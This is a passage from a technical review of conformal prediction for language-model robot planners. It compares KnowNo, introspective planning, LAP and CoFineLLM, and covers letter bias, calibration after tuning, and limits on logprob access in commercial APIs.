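| Office kitchen | Simple Set | 76% | 87% | 2.38 | 81% of scenes |

The reduction is 14 percentage points in both tests. In the sorting test, Simple Set asked at least once in every trial, and KnowNo did so in 92% of trials.

This search removed Simple Set's main handicap, which is that a user who wanted 76% success could not have known to request 58%. So the remaining 14 points probably come from how each method builds its sets. Simple Set has to reach its total in every scene, so it adds options wherever the top one falls short. KnowNo's single cut-off can leave the second option out, which fits the theorem that a single cut-off gives the smallest sets when the scores are true probabilities. The experiments did not include a calibrated version of the cumulative rule, which would have separated the effects of calibration and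 the cut-off.

Some of the extra options that Simple Set keeps look absurd to a person. When asked to bring a bag of chips, KnowNo's planner picked up the multigrain chips, while Simple Set also kept the option of putting the jalapeño chips in the recycling bin. Ren and colleagues drew these examples at random from the scenes where KnowNo acted correctly and Simple Set asked for help, so they illustrate how the methods differ but don't show how often this happens.

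KnowNo does not reduce the number of questions when every instruction is ambiguous. In a test with two robot arms, the user might ask for a mango without saying which side of the table he or she was on. With a target success rate of 85%, the planner was right in 84% of scenes and asked a question in 92%.

### Letter bias and position bias

On a multiple-choice question, a model may prefer a letter regardless of the answer it labels, perhaps because "A" is a more common token than "D". This is called letter bias or token bias. A model may also prefer a position in the list, such as the first or last option, which is called position bias. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that moving the right answer from A to D cannot separate the two biases, because the letter and the position change together.

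Ren and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced their main model, Google's PaLM-2L, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (both now outdated). GPT-3.5 strongly favoured options D and E over A and B. The planner still made correct plans in 87% of kitchen scenes, against a target of 85%, because the guarantee holds for any score. But the average set size rose from 2.22 to 2.50, and the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

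This example shows how a bias toward certain letters leads a planner to ask questions. Suppose an unbiased model would give the right action a score of 0.70, a rival action 0.15 and the other three 0.05 each. A biased model triples the scores of D and E, and all five scores are then divided by their new sum.

| | Right action | Rival action |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased model | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Biased model, right action on A, rival on D | 0.50 | 0.32 |
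| Biased model, right action on D, rival on A | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In the same scene, the right action scores 0.50 or 0.84, depending only on how the options are shuffled among the letters. Calibration has to allow for shuffles that give the right action a low score, so the cut-off drops, and other actions pass more often when they land on D or E.

Shuffling therefore breaks the link between an action's letter and the order in which the model wrote the actions, but it doesn't remove the bias from any single scene. That link can be strong. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when models write complete multiple-choice questions, Llama models tend to put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all of them used D too rarely. Without shuffling, a planner's letter scores could partly reflect where the model tends to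 put good answers.

A developer can reduce the bias by asking the second question several times with the options in different orders and averaging each action's score. With five options, five rotations of the list put every action on every letter once. This takes five queries instead of one, and the calibration scenes need the same averaging. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calls reordering the options the only workable remedy when an API returns text without probabilities.

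Newer models still have these preferences, but the preferred option varies by model. With five options, as in KnowNo, *SCOPE* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Llama models favoured the first, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the middle ones relatively often. *GYROval* concludes from earlier studies that the size of the bias, but not its direction, is well established. A developer who changes models should therefore expect a different bias and has to calibrate again.

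In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the bias affects accuracy in models from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. They put the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, then C, then D. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

| Model | Letter only | Letter only, after five worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning first |
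|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

KnowNo's second query corresponds to the first column, where even the very large DeepSeek-V4 has a gap of 8.1 points. Reasoning before the answer narrows the gap for most models, and models with a long built-in reasoning phase have almost no gap. Worked examples helped some models, but with them the smallest model lost 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suspect that the correct letters in these examples may be unevenly distributed.

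The gap also varied with the language of the instruction. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. These figures all measure accuracy. A model's letter probabilities can shift with position even when its accuracy doesn't, so the bias in a planner's scores may be larger.

### When the next token is not a letter

Dividing by the sum of the five letters' probabilities assumes that the model is about to write one of those letters, but chat models often begin with a sentence instead. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this goes wrong. If a model starts with "I believe the answer is A", it puts most of its probability on "I", leaving little for the letters. If it starts with "A possible answer could be C", it puts a high probability on the article "A", which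 the planner wrongly counts as the first option.

Dividing by the total hides the first kind of error. If the letters have raw probabilities of 0.008, 0.001, 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0002, they total only 0.01, but the top score after division is 0.80, which looks confident.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get the question right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In 118 of 120 cases, Qwen3-4B was about to answer the quoted question instead. The five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but dividing each number's probability by that total still produced an ordinary-looking forecast.

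Across three Qwen3 models, the probability that a question the reader got right received a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong was 0.49, no better than chance. It rose to 0.62 when the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about".

A planner's prompt also quotes the user's instruction before asking its own question, so a similar mix-up is conceivable. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers before dividing by it, and treat a median total below one half as a warning. This check needs no labelled scenes. A low total does not break coverage, but it can lead the planner to ask more questions.

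### How well calibrated are letter probabilities?

Ren and colleagues hope that a model's probabilities come close to the true ones. This is reasonable for base models, which have only learned to predict text. Most models that developers use today have also been trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, which changes the letter probabilities.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the two versions of six open models on MMLU questions. They sorted the letter probabilities of all four options into ten bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and compared the average probability in each band with the share of options that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between these two figures, weighted by the number of options in each band, so a perfect score is zero. The tuned versions below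 received their questions in the chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

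Tuning made every model more accurate but made its letter probabilities less reliable. Most of this loss of reliability came from the tuning itself, and a little came from the chat format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to training incentives. Developers optimize for accuracy and rarely measure calibration, and most benchmarks reward guessing because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

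Conformal calibration uses only the order of the scores, so for a planner, the shape of the error matters more than its size. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) examined that shape across five model families and four sets of multiple-choice questions. It found that many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question, though Mistral's models were an exception.

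Among models that reason before they answer, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities collapsed in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options, and their probabilities stayed spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they had no access to the training details.

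Suppose a planner's model always puts at least 0.99 on one letter and is right in 80% of scenes. With a target of 80%, the cut-off is about 0.99, and the robot never asks. With a target of 90%, the prediction sets must also contain the right action in half of the scenes the model gets wrong. The right action's probability in those scenes may be only 0.002, so the cut-off falls to that level. The number of questions then depends on how very small probabilities compare. If wrong actions score below 0.002 in the scenes the model gets right, the robot asks only in scenes the model gets wrong, but if they score above it, the robot asks in nearly every scene.

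Tuning does not always lead to more questions. When Ren and colleagues ran KnowNo with an instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2L, the help rate stayed at 67%. Its plans were right in 86% of kitchen scenes, compared with 87% for the original. The person had shorter lists to choose from, as the average set size fell from 2.22 to 1.86, mainly because sets of three and four options became rarer.

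## Can better prompts, feasibility checks or fine-tuning improve letter probabilities?

If a planner asks too many questions, its developer can try to improve the letter probabilities that go into the conformal step without changing the step itself. The planner can show the model worked explanations before it picks a letter, or multiply each letter's probability by an estimate of whether the action is possible. Both methods need a model that returns token probabilities. The developer can also fine-tune the model, which usually requires its weights.

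### Worked explanations

KnowNo's second query makes the model pick a letter immediately, without examples or room to reason. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) adds both. It builds a knowledge base of explained decisions before deployment.

1. Take a task for which a person has marked the valid options, such as "Place the tray in the oven" when the counter holds a metal tray and a plastic one.
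2. Have the model write a lettered list of candidate actions.
3. Show the model the valid options and have it explain why they are valid. Here the plastic tray would melt, so only the metal tray will do and the robot has nothing to ask.
4. Store the explanation under the instruction's embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

For each new instruction, the planner retrieves the three entries with the most similar instructions. With these in the prompt, the model lists candidate actions and explains which are feasible. The model then chooses a letter with the explanation still in the prompt, and the planner calibrates the letter probabilities as KnowNo does.

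The model sees the answers before it writes the stored explanations. Liang and colleagues compared this with a method that retrieves explanations the model wrote without seeing any answers. Some of those explanations were misleading, and after conformal calibration the method produced larger prediction sets with more irrelevant options.

The help rate alone doesn't distinguish useful questions from needless ones, so Liang and colleagues add six measures. One is the exact set rate, the share of scenes whose prediction set contains exactly the options that fit the instruction. Another is the overask rate, the share of unambiguous scenes in which the planner still asks for help. A third is the overstep rate, the share of wrong or overconfident choices among the scenes where the planner acts without asking.

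The table shows their results with GPT-4 Turbo, 400 calibration tasks, 200 test tasks and a target of 85%. The first test uses a kitchen scene like KnowNo's, and the second adds more hazards, such as ovens, fryers and trays of different materials. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Method | Success | Help rate | Exact set | Overask | Overstep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 83.0 | 72.0 | 37.0 | 47.6 | 37.5 |
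| Kitchen | Explanations, calibrated | 83.0 | 60.5 | 53.5 | 3.2 | 25.3 |
| Kitchen | Explanations, uncalibrated list | 99.5 | 68.5 | 94.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Kitchen with hazards | KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 |
| Kitchen with hazards | Explanations, calibrated | 87.5 | 63.0 | 58.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Kitchen with hazards | Explanations, uncalibrated list | 96.5 | 67.5 | 93.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

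In the first test, the two calibrated planners succeeded equally often, so we can compare how often they asked questions. The percentages imply that 63 of the 200 scenes were unambiguous. KnowNo asked in 144 scenes, 30 of them unambiguous. The planner with explanations asked in 121 scenes, 2 of them unambiguous. It therefore asked needlessly in 28 fewer scenes and asked in 5 more scenes where the instruction was ambiguous.

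The number of oversteps hardly changed. KnowNo overstepped in 21 of the 56 scenes where it acted alone, and the planner with explanations did so in 20 of 79. The overstep rate fell because the planner with explanations acted alone more often. Calibration keeps the share of missed right actions near its target whichever confidence score is used, so a better score mainly reduces the number of questions the planner asks. A developer who wants fewer mistakes has to choose a smaller ε.

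Both methods ran on the same model, so a stronger model does not explain the gain. In the hazard test, KnowNo's help rate was 94.0% with the older GPT-3.5 and 77.5% with GPT-4 Turbo. Adding explanations lowered the GPT-3.5 rate to 71.5%, a larger drop than changing the model produced.

Liang and colleagues also report that their method gets a higher confidence cut-off than KnowNo at the same target, which they interpret as a tighter guarantee. This is weak evidence, because rescaling the scores can raise the cut-off without changing any prediction set. The drop in overasking at equal success is better evidence that correct actions now rank higher across scenes.

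### Why the uncalibrated list did better

The uncalibrated planner uses the same explanations but has the model write a list of valid options instead of scoring letters. Its lists were exactly right in more than 90% of scenes, compared with less than 60% for the calibrated sets. But it offers no guarantee, and users cannot choose its success rate.

Liang and colleagues leave this gap to future work. They separately list the limitation that the letter question assumes exactly one option is right. This assumption may explain part of the gap. Suppose the user wants cookies baked, and the explanation concludes that the glass tray and the metal tray are both safe. The model must divide its probability between their two letters. If it gives one 0.9 and the other 0.1, the second may miss the cut-off, and the robot would then pick a tray without asking.

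Liang and colleagues tried to drop the assumption by scoring whole sets of options. The planner prompts the model to answer whether a given set contains exactly the valid options, then calibrates on the probability of "yes". With five options, there are 31 sets to score. The results were more conservative than those from the letter probabilities, so they kept the letters.

Reasoning before the answer may be another cause. An explanation that reaches the wrong conclusion could make the letter probabilities collapse onto one option, as they do in some reasoning models. It is hard to set a cut-off that works when a wrong letter has a probability near one.

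### What the explanations cost

The longer prompts and explanations roughly doubled the cost of the kitchen test with GPT-4, from $4.80 for KnowNo to $9.80 for the uncalibrated version of introspective planning. The method also needs labelled scenes for the knowledge base, separate from the calibration scenes. If a calibration scene were in the knowledge base, the planner would retrieve that scene's own entry, with the answer. The right action would then score close to one during calibration but not in new scenes, so the cut-off would be too strict. Success rates were 83% to 87.5% at a target of 85%, which suggests that no large leak of this kind affected the experiments.

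The knowledge base can be fairly small. In tests with GPT-3.5, 100 entries were enough for the ordinary kitchen tasks, and going beyond 200 brought little or no improvement even in the hazard test. A developer with 400 labelled scenes could therefore use 100 for explanations and keep 300 for calibration.

### Multiplying by feasibility

Language models sometimes propose actions with objects that are not there, especially when the user's wording suggests them. In an example from Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, the user asks for a coffee cup, and the model offers "pick up coffee cup" although the robot has detected no such object. LAP keeps KnowNo's two queries and adds a feasibility term to the score:

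score(y) = p(y) × a(y)

Here p(y) is the normalized letter probability of action y, and a(y) estimates whether the action is possible and safe in the scene. Mullen and Manocha compute a(y) in three ways.

The object check compares the objects named in the action with the list of objects the robot has found. The term is 1 if all of them are on the list and 0 otherwise. The check needs no further query to the model.

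The true/false query gives the model a few worked examples, then the scene, one candidate action and the question "Is this possible and safe given the provided knowledge of the scene?" The feasibility term is the normalized probability of the token "True". The planner must repeat this query for every option, but a developer can change the criterion by rewording the question, for instance to keep the robot out of a certain room.

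A vision model searches the camera image for each object named in the action, and the detector score is the average of the resulting probabilities. If an object appears in the same place as one already on the list, the term drops to 0, because the language model has probably made up a second name for the same object.

In the bowl scene from the KnowNo paper, the plastic bowl had a letter probability of 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41. If the true/false query returned 0.9 for the plastic bowl and 0.1 for the metal one, the scores would become 0.40 and 0.04. A cut-off between these two scores would let the robot use the plastic bowl without asking.

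### Does the feasibility term cut the number of questions?

Mullen and Manocha tested LAP with GPT-4 on simulated and real robots. In the simulated test, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls on a table, and the object check alone worked best. At a 60% success rate, it reduced the help rate from KnowNo's 30.1% to 8.9%. In the real kitchen test, a wheeled robot drove to the right object, and a person placed the object in its basket because the robot had no arm. The best score there was the letter probability multiplied by both the object check and the true/false query. At a 70% success rate, the robot needed help in 42% of scenes, compared with 63% for KnowNo. This drop of 21 percentage points is the source of the reported relative reduction of over 33%.

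Neither planner used a calibrated cut-off in this comparison. Mullen and Manocha tried cut-offs from 0.0000001 to 0.7 on the test scenes, measured success and help at each, and compared the two methods at equal success. This is a fair test of the scores, because varying one cut-off shared by all the scenes measures how well a score ranks actions across them. But it doesn't show what cut-off a separate calibration set would give. The guarantee would hold for LAP's score as for any other, though the reduction in help at a target of 85% or 95% success could differ from that at 70%.

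LAP also needed less help than KnowNo with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and by a wider margin than with GPT-4. Using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo only for the true/false query increased the help rate by less than 4% on average. When asked to list candidate actions, GPT-4 Turbo often asked for clarification instead, which capped the success rate the planner could reach whatever score was used.

The safety part of the gain may be smaller for hazards that the true/false prompt's examples do not mention. One of those examples is a metal bowl in a microwave, marked "False", and the kitchen test includes instructions to put a bowl in the microwave. KnowNo's figures here also differ from those in the original paper for a reason unrelated to the score. The original paper used a different prompt for each kind of ambiguity in the tabletop test, whereas Mullen and Manocha used one prompt for all of them,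 since a robot would not know in advance which kind it faced.

### Feasibility as a probability

In *LBAP*, Mullen and Manocha (2025) present a revised version of the method, which they describe as Bayesian inference. It adjusts the model's confidence for scene grounding and world knowledge, which correspond roughly to the object check and the true/false query. They report the same reduction of over 33% at a 70% success rate.

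The product in the 2024 formula resembles Bayes' rule, with the letter probability as the prior and the feasibility term as the likelihood. Bayes' rule would also divide each product by the sum of the products in the scene, whereas the 2024 formula compares the raw product with the cut-off. Dividing keeps the ranking of options within a scene but can change how options from different scenes rank against each other, and therefore the prediction sets. In the bowl scene, suppose the two remaining options have letter probabilities of 0.08 and 0.03 and also have a feasibility of 0.9. Dividing by the sum would then raise the plastic bowl's score from 0.40 to 0.74, so the robot could use a stricter cut-off and still act in this scene. A developer can compute both versions from the same queries and compare them on spare scenes.

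If an object check returns only 0 or 1 and the robot's vision software misses the object the user wants, the right action scores 0. If this happens in more than a share ε of the calibration scenes, the conformal planner's cut-off drops to 0 and every option passes, including the impossible ones. This could not occur in Mullen and Manocha's main tests because they gave the planner a correct list of objects. In a small test with 20 scenes, they used a vision-language model to list the objects, and it invented objects in four of them. The detector score was very useful for filtering these out.

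LAP needs no training data, but users must still choose its prompts and feasibility terms. Mullen and Manocha tried several sets of prompt examples and kept the best, although the results differed little. Choosing examples this way is tuning, so it needs its own scenes.

### Fine-tuning for smaller sets

Mullen and Manocha also tried fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, which did not require access to the weights. They left some kinds of ambiguity out of the training data to see whether the model would generalize. In the simulated test, training the model to write better options increased the help rate by 14% on average, largely because of the ambiguities it had not seen. Training it to choose letters reduced the help rate by less than 5% on average, but the robot asked for help more often with the unseen ambiguities. GPT-4 without fine-tuning did better at most success rates.

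Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for giving the right option a high probability, and it takes no account of the cut-off. *CoFineLLM* adds the cut-off to the training objective. The method, which *CoFineLLM* presents in its published form at a 2026 conference on learning and control, minimizes the loss

L = L_CE + λ · L_CP

L_CE is the standard cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the right action's probability. L_CP is the average, over the training examples, of

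1(p_right ≥ δ) × max(0, p_rival − δ)

where δ is the current cut-off on confidence, p_right is the probability of the right action, and p_rival is the highest probability of any other action. The first factor is 1 if the right action passes the cut-off and 0 if it does not. The weight λ is 0.1 in the main experiment.

Suppose δ is 0.30, the right action has probability 0.55 and the most likely wrong action has 0.40. Both exceed δ, so the robot would have to ask for help, and L_CP is 0.10. If the wrong action had 0.25, the set would contain only the right action and L_CP would be zero. L_CP would also be zero if the right action had only 0.20, because the model should learn to find the right action, which L_CE trains it to do, before it learns to exclude others.

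The cut-off δ changes as the model improves, so the procedure recalculates it on a calibration set every ten training epochs, using the lowest-scoring right action in each mission as KnowNo does. Because all scenes share this δ, the loss lowers the scores of high-scoring wrong actions in any scene, as a single cut-off requires, whereas cross-entropy is calculated for each scene separately.

### Results in the grid world

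The test planner was Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, a very small open model from Google. Training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. The model steered an agent through a simulated 6-by-6 grid with coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. At every step it chose among six numbered actions, such as "turn left", "go forward" and "pick up". Missions ranged from going to an object to placing one object next to another. There were 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for testing.

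Before training, the model was confidently wrong. With a target of 95%, all six actions passed at every step, so the agent always asked for help. Cross-entropy training alone reduced the help rate to 12.7% of steps. Adding the conformal term reduced it to 9.7% and raised the share of missions completed without any question from 41.2% to 49.8%.

The next table shows the help rate for other targets, using the model trained for 95%. All figures are averages over three runs.

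| Target | Cross-entropy only | With conformal term |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from a more competent model. The conformal term saves about three more questions per hundred steps at targets up to 95%, and about one more at 96%. Cross-entropy training used the same data and procedure, so this smaller saving comes from the new loss. The term improved results at every weight tested, with help rates of 10.1% at λ = 0.3 and 11.5% at λ = 0.5.

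In this setting, a model trained with an earlier conformal loss, designed for image classifiers, learned nothing and kept asking for help at every step. The loss has no cross-entropy term, and small changes to the weights barely affect it when the model's probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

The missions in this test do not depend on a user's private wishes. For "Pick up the yellow ball", the agent must work out whether to turn left or go forward, and a user would find a question about that pointless. Fine-tuning can remove such questions by making the model better at the task, but it cannot determine which of two bowls a user means, so the reduction in questions may not carry over to kitchen instructions.

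Measured coverage was also higher than it should be, at 98.7% for a 95% target and 97.0% for an 85% target. The recipe should land close to the target if scores do not tie. The agent therefore asked more questions than the target required. One possible reason for the high coverage is that the agent can complete many missions by more than one route, so a plan can succeed without following the one in the calibration data.

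### Which scenes to keep apart

A fine-tuned planner needs training scenes, scenes for recalculating δ during training, and fresh scenes for the final cut-off. Reusing training scenes for calibration would be a serious mistake, because the model has learned their right answers. Reusing the scenes that set δ is probably less harmful, because they affect the weights only through that one number. The guarantee still requires fresh scenes, but labelling another 400 adds little work when 4,000 missions have been labelled for training.

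### New surroundings

*CoFineLLM* also reports a test on 80 missions in a different setting, a 3 by 5 grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Both models kept the cut-off from the original grid, so the coverage guarantee no longer applied. With a target of 95%, the model trained with the conformal term reached 98.1% coverage and asked for help at 6.0% of steps, compared with 95.1% and 11.7% for the model trained with cross-entropy alone. A small physical robot with an arm also carried out some of the plans in a miniature street scene.

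Good coverage here is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of robustness. The objects were new, but the six actions and four kinds of mission were the same, and the smaller grid probably made the missions shorter. The agent needed less help in the new setting than in the one it had trained on, which suggests that the new missions were easier. In LAP's fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, the test included kinds of ambiguity missing from training, and those were the cases where the fine-tuned models did worse.

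## What can a planner see of a model that it reaches only through an API?

KnowNo needs the probability of a letter, LAP's true/false query needs the probability of the token "True", and CoFineLLM needs the model's weights. Many of the strongest models are available only through an API, where a planner sends text to the provider's computers and sees only what the provider returns. In late 2026, that was often just text.

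### Three levels of access

A developer who has a model's weights can read its logits, the raw scores for every token in the vocabulary. The developer can use them to compute the probability of any letter, however unlikely, and of any sentence, including one the model did not write. The developer can also fine-tune the model with any loss.

At the second level, the API returns logprobs for the few most likely tokens at each position. A logprob is the logarithm of a token's probability, so −0.69 means a probability of 0.50 and −4.6 means 0.01. KnowNo's letter query works with these logprobs as long as the letters are among the listed tokens. Developers can't use them to score a sentence they supply, because the logprobs cover only the tokens of the model's own reply, as OpenAI's *Create chat completion* specifies.

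At the third level, the planner sees only the model's text. It can count how often an answer recurs or ask the model how confident it is. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, focus on models without visible internals because, they write, this describes all the leading models.

They also show that a developer can add information that the API doesn't provide. They train a small classifier to predict whether an answer is right, using existing confidence scores and the model's record on the most similar questions in a labelled reference set. The classifier consistently outperformed those scores alone. For a planner, the record on similar scenes could help rank actions across scenes, which a single cut-off for all scenes depends on. The reference scenes would have to be separate from the calibration set.

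### What the providers returned in late 2026

OpenAI's API can list up to 20 tokens at each position, though it sometimes returns fewer than requested. Its reasoning models, which write a long text before they reply, are more restricted. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and logprob settings unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so a planner cannot get letter probabilities from them. It can get them from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by switching reasoning off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page also rules out fine-tuning.

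Google used to offer a similar list. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* describes a setting for 1 to 20 alternative tokens and demonstrates it by sorting a sentence into one of three categories, much like KnowNo's second query. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers reported that requests that had worked until that day were returning errors. J_Kvt later asked on the same forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug. Someone replied that the 3.x models no longer return logprobs and that this is intended. The reply does not cover Gemini 4.

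Google also deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026. According to a blog post by Schmalbach on Google's migration guide, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept the setting but ignore it, so a planner can lose control over the variety of its answers without getting an error. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, records that developers who move from Gemini 2.5 to the newer Flash models can also no longer write the first words of the model's reply. Doing so was one way to make a chat model's next token a letter.

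*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, June 2026) reports that only two of the nine models it tested returned logprobs, GPT-4o mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The other seven included Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Both Llama models have public weights, so a model with public weights can still return only text when someone else hosts it.

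The count of seven is probably too high. It includes GPT-4.1 nano, but a developer in the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* posted a working request for 20 of its likely tokens. It also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which J_Kvt found still returned them. What a planner receives depends on the host and the form of the request as well as the model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another developer showed that GPT-5.1 could accept a request for likely tokens but return none if a second field was missing.

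| Model | Logprobs | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none | not accepted |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | up to 20 tokens with reasoning off | accepted with reasoning off |
| GPT-4o mini | up to 20 tokens | accepted |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | none | ignored |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | accepted |
| Llama 3.1 (70B), as Sun and colleagues reached it | yes | accepted |
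| Llama 3.1 (8B), as Sun and colleagues reached it | none | accepted |
| Any open-weight model on the developer's own computers | every token | accepted |

Nobody will be able to repeat several planner experiments on the same models once those models go out of service. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October 2026. The LAP tests used all three, and introspective planning used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

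On 11 November 2026, Google released Gemini Decision 1, which may partly reverse the trend. It has an interface for what Releasebot describes as fast, calibrated decisions between categories, and a planner could submit its candidate actions as the categories. The announcement does not specify whether the interface returns a number for every category, which conformal calibration would need. Even if it does, calibrated numbers do not guarantee small prediction sets.

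### When the right letter is missing from the list

A list of twenty tokens may omit some of the five letters, because it can also include other words and formatting marks that a chat model might open with. If the model gives one letter most of the probability, the others may be too improbable to appear. The letter "A" may also appear twice, with and without a space before it, in which case the planner should add the two probabilities.

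A missing letter has no score, and if the planner gives every missing letter a confidence of zero, the scores do not distinguish a missing right answer from a missing wrong one. With 400 calibration scenes and a target of 85%, q̂ is the 341st smallest nonconformity score. If the right letter is missing in 59 scenes, those scenes have the 59 highest scores, and q̂ still comes from a scene where the right letter was present. If it is missing in 60, q̂ is 1, the confidence threshold is zero, and every option passes in every scene, so the robot always asks for help. With a target of 95%, this happens once the right letter is missing in 20 scenes.

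The planner can score a missing letter with the probability of the last token on the list instead of zero, because the letter cannot be more probable than that token. Missing letters still tie within a scene but no longer across scenes. If the last listed token has probability 0.002 in one scene and 0.00001 in another, a cut-off of 0.001 admits the missing letters in the first scene and rejects them in the second. Coverage holds as long as the planner applies the same rule to the calibration scenes.

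OpenAI's interface also lets a developer add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding the same bias to all five letters would multiply their probabilities by the same factor, which would move them up the list without changing their scores after division by their sum. This works only if the returned logprobs include the bias. OpenAI's reference does not specify whether they do, so a developer has to test it.

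Rounding can create the same ties as a short list. In the yes/no questions that Sun and colleagues tested, between 65% and 94% of the scores from token probabilities were above 0.99. After rounding to four decimals, only 24 to 91 different values remained for each combination of model and dataset. If a planner's top letter has probability 0.99998, the probabilities of the other letters all round to zero and tie, so the planner should keep the logprobs at full precision.

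### Letter probabilities after reasoning

Suppose an API did return logprobs for a reasoning model, or the developer ran an open one. The letter's probability would still be harder to interpret, because the model writes a reasoning text before the letter and could have written many others. If r stands for a reasoning text and a for an answer, the overall probability of the answer is

p(a) = Σ p(r) × p(a | r)

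where the sum runs over all the texts the model might write. Reading the letter's probability after one text gives only p(a | r), the probability of the answer given that text. By then the text has usually argued for one option, so this number is often close to 0 or 1.

Suppose that three in five reasoning texts for the bowl scene conclude that the user wants the plastic bowl, and the rest conclude that the user wants the metal one.

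| | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl |
|---|---|---|
| After a text that favours plastic | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| After a text that favours metal | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Average over all texts | 0.60 | 0.39 |

With a cut-off of 0.35, the average scores would put both bowls in the prediction set, so the robot would ask. A planner that reads the letters after a single text never asks in this scene, and in two runs out of five it puts the metal bowl in the microwave. Coverage still holds because the calibration scores contain the same randomness, but a score that jumps between 0.98 and 0.02 in the same scene cannot identify the scenes where the robot should ask.

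The loss is smaller for models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose letter probabilities stay spread out after reasoning. Introspective planning has the same structure even with an ordinary model, because it reads the letter probabilities after a single explanation.

The planner can estimate an answer's average probability by generating several texts, but the model must reason again for each one. When the individual probabilities are near 0 or 1, their average is almost the same as the share of texts that end in that answer. In this example, the plastic bowl's average is 0.596 and its share is 0.60. Reading the probabilities is slightly more precise than counting letters because it removes the randomness in drawing the final letter, but most of the randomness comes from the texts. A planner that samples many texts therefore does nearly as well with text-only access as with logprobs.

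Switching reasoning off avoids the problem, and for some GPT-6 models it is the only way to get logprobs. But it may also make the planner less accurate and increase position bias, which reasoning reduced in most of the models Li and colleagues tested. A compromise is to have a reasoning model write the candidate actions and a second model, without reasoning, choose one by its letter. Coverage holds if the same two models also handle the calibration scenes, but the help rate depends on how well the second model separates right actions from wrong ones.

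### Methods that need more access than they claim

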